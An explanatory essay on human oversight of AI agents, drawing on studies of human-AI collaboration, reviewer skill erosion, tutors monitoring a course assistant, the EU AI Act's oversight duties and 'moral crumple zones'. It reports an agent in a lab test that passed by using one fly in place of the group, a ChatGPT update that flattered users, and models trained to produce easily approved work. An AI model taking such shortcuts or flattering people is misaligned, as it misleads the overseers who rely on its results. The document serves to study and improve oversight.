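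In the newer analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The experiments may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. Dividing it is still sensible. The agent can copy and add up prices while the buyer decides whether a supplier's promise about December is good enough.

It may also help if the reviewer can question the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older models. People got 55.5% right alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that talking to GPT-4o added 24 percentage points and talking to Llama-3.1-8B added 16, although Llama got only 39% right by itself. People improved even on questions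 the AI couldn't answer alone.

They then applied the same method to data from 1,621 people who had received fixed advice and explanations from an AI and couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two datasets involved different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not be the only reason for the difference. But a reviewer who can only approve or reject a finished report is in much the same position as the people who couldn't reply. The buyer could instead ask the agent where the pallet charge came from and whether the quotation mentions any other fees.

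When people answered exam questions with an AI, those who did best alone weren't always the best with AI. At least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to how well they worked alone. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI knew tended to work with it better. A company choosing reviewers therefore can't rely only on their knowledge of the subject, though finding the mistakes in an AI's report is a different job from answering exam questions with it.

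### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill it needs

A reviewer who knows more than the agent today may lose that advantage. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who hand work to an agent gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. When there is more material than they can take in, they also start to approve work because it reads well. If a company treats those approvals as evidence of success and trains its models on them, the models learn to produce work that is easy to approve, which gives people even less reason to look closely.

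The evidence for these steps varies. Experiments support the claims that people accept wrong suggestions and that they prefer and trust AI systems that agree with them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but brain activity during writing is weak evidence of whether someone could later find a mistake in an essay. They rely mainly on interviews and personal accounts for the claim that developers become distant from their code.

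The claim that months of supervising agents make people worse at supervising them relies largely on older research, including aviation studies and Bainbridge's argument about process plants. The comparison with those settings is plausible but imperfect, because a buyer who checks prices against quotations still gets some practice, unlike a plant operator who only watches dials.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential problem. The ChatGPT update that flattered users shows that training on approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that tired reviewers were the cause.

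One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and relies on the user to authorise each step. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The contrast with search engines is stronger for an agent that places orders than for one that writes a report, which the user can judge in their own time, much like search results.

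Some engineers who use agents heavily worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. Anthropic (2025) found this concern when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". Others said they were learning faster and could now work in areas they had previously avoided.

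A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might propose. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Junior staff may find that experience harder to get, because people were taking questions to Claude that they used to ask colleagues. One employee noticed that junior staff came to them with questions less often.

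The engineers reported this worry, but nobody tested whether they had become worse at finding faults. In August 2025, when the best models available to them were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so most were still closely involved in it. Engineers who delegate more to today's models may get less practice.

### Leaving routine checks to software

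Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. A program can compare every price in a report with its quotation in a few seconds, checking the last as accurately as the first. The buyer can then focus on the supplier's promise about December. People also can't introduce errors into correct figures if they no longer retype or correct them. In the earlier experiment with dangerous commands, an automated check caught far more than people did, which supports this approach, at least for dangers that are easy to describe in advance.

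But routine checks also give the buyer practice, and after a year without them the buyer may miss a new kind of charge. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

This needn't take much time. Suppose the buyer delegates a comparison every week and saves about two hours each time. Doing one in 13 by hand, or one every three months, would give up about 8% of the time saved and show whether the buyer can still do a comparison without help. It is uncertain whether four comparisons a year are enough to maintain the skill, and someone new to the job would need many more.

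### Eight tutors and 2,493 conversations

A skilled reviewer can still stop caring about the work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. At that minimum, the tutors would cover 480 of the 2,493 interactions in 12 weeks, or about a fifth.

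The workload was manageable, and the tutors could decide how to do the job. But they found it repetitive and described it as "boring" and "like a chore", and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. For the first two months the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality before using them. The tutors also missed contact with the students, which was what they valued in the rest of their job.

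The researchers introduced six changes in week 9:

| Change | What it let tutors do | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose conversations by features such as length | Popular, and made the work less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Show a conversation to the other tutors with a comment | Popular, and created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Read responses to their own comments | Useful, but tutors wanted responses more often |
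| Revised assistant | See it give shorter explanations and less revealing hints, as they had asked | Made the work seem more worthwhile, but happened only once |
| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over |
| Student messaging | Write to the student in a conversation | Allowed direct corrections, but students couldn't reply |

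After the changes, all but one of the tutors felt more competent at the task. Several had praised peer sharing, yet all but one rated their sense of connection with others the same or lower. Faas and colleagues think that a little contact may have made the tutors more aware of how much was missing.

The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and all six changes arrived together, so their ratings can't show which change made the difference. The study also measured how tutors felt about the work, rather than how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. The filter could make review less reliable, because the conversations tutors choose aren't a random sample. A team could avoid this by assigning three conversations at random and letting each tutor choose two.

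No interface could fix the lack of an agreed standard. One tutor noticed that they had treated the same thing as a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another. Another said tutors didn't know exactly how the AI was supposed to behave. Faas and colleagues argue that somebody in charge has to decide how it should behave. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens the conversation decides.

The same applies to the buyer's company. If one manager wants the lowest price and another wants the safest delivery, the buyer will reject a report that they would have approved the week before. The company also has to reward careful review. Mitchell and colleagues advise against setting targets for the volume of output or choosing a reviewer who benefits when the work passes. For example, a buyer whose bonus depends on the number of orders placed has a reason to overlook the pallet charge.

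### One fly in place of the group

Even a motivated expert may need to check much more than the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), by two researchers at the institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those figures across the group.

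The agent produced a tidy file with figures close enough to the correct ones to pass the test. When the scientists checked its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. The buyer's agent could make a similar mistake by estimating a supplier's usual delivery time from one typical order.

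Another task was to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions when a fly walks. If they don't, something went wrong before the agent labelled anything. This check takes seconds, but thinking of it requires knowing how flies walk.

The graph can't reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers list items from 0, while MATLAB numbers them from 1, so an agent that moves data between the two languages without adjusting the numbering can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program runs without an error and the graph still looks plausible. To find the fault, the scientist has to know that the agent used both languages and compare a few labels with the video.

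The laboratory also debated how much to tell an agent in advance. Short instructions gave the data, the goal and the form of the result, while long ones added intermediate steps and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that long instructions could "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's ability. That doesn't matter to the buyer, who only wants a correct report, but someone who knows the method has to write the long instructions. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions, while the long ones cost more to run.

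Passi and Singh conclude that a person can usefully step in only if they understand the agent, can see what it is doing and can direct it. They argue that developers mostly provide ways to step in, such as pause buttons, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about where American presidents were born. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

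The laboratory's staff were testing agents, so they had time to investigate a result that had already passed, but most people at work don't have that time. These cases show what can go wrong and what it takes to notice, but not how often agents take such shortcuts.

### Measuring how well someone reviews

A company can measure whether its reviewers find mistakes. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law discussed how to do this. They suggest recording how many faulty outputs reviewers detect and override, whether reviewers follow the agreed procedure, and the long-term results. They also recommend comparing interfaces and revising the arrangements repeatedly, because the first version is unlikely to be right.

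A colleague can estimate the buyer's detection rate by planting known errors in the buyer's reports. If the colleague plants ten errors over a month and the buyer finds seven, the estimated rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. If the buyer finds 28 of 40 over four months, the interval narrows to about 53% to 83%. The colleague should also count how often the buyer changes something that was right. Before the reports go out, the colleague should remove any planted errors the buyer missed.

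Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a person needs a break, different work or more training, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance. If an employer used the scores to decide pay, employees would have a reason to hunt for planted errors and neglect real ones that look different.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, will have to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build in measures such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system,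 to carry out.

Under the Act, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Langer and colleagues note that the Act gives few details about technical design. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers should be able to do but don't address whether they realistically can at every decision.

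These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, shortly before they were due to take effect on August 2. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

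Most of the buyer's work falls outside Article 14. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses. Comparing box suppliers, drafting emails to them and filing invoices are not among these uses. Someone using an AI system privately has no oversight duty under the Act either.

The same assistant could come under the rules if the company used it to choose warehouse staff. The European Commission published draft guidelines on such cases in May 2026. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. An employer therefore can't avoid the rules just by having a manager click "approve". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the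 Commission also presumes some tools that look routine to be high-risk, including software that schedules shifts or targets job advertisements.

Exceptions within these areas cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work, improvements to finished human work, and checks for unusual patterns in past decisions. Sorting job applications into folders by vacancy might qualify, but it would be hard to argue that ranking the applicants does. A system in one of these areas that builds profiles of individuals is always high-risk, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. The law firm Freshfields says an agent's connected steps generally count together, so a company can't exempt a recruitment agent by splitting it into small tasks.

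### Blame without control

A company can appoint a reviewer and give them controls but still leave them unable to prevent harm. Passi and Singh call such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, because they absorb the blame for a failure that others caused, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask before taking important actions. Passi and Singh object that being allowed to interrupt an agent doesn't give users control if they can't tell when to interrupt it.

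Legal duties could make this worse. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A provider could protect itself with a long list of checks that nobody has time to carry out. But the Act makes the provider mainly responsible for designing oversight, and it requires the deployer to give overseers real authority, so merely putting an employee's name on a form wouldn't be enough.

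According to one contribution to the Dagstuhl seminar, an overseer is effective only if they have enough control over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, and suitable intentions. On this account, control and access also make someone morally responsible. A reviewer who couldn't see the fault or stop the agent would therefore not be responsible for the harm, even if they signed off on the work, but a reviewer who had the facts, time and power to act and approved the work unread would be.

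Suppose the buyer's company has an agent place 60 orders a day and asks the buyer to approve them all in the half hour before the suppliers' deadline. That leaves 30 seconds for each order. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, checking all 60 would take 20 hours. When a wrong order goes through, the record will show that the buyer approved it, although whoever set up the process made a proper check impossible.

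Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access, make it redo the work or challenge a result, and give those people time to do so. For the buyer, this could mean approving only orders above €5,000, receiving them in the morning, and being allowed to miss the deadline when something looks wrong. If the company won't accept a late order, the manager who insists on the deadline should sign for the orders the buyer had no time to check.
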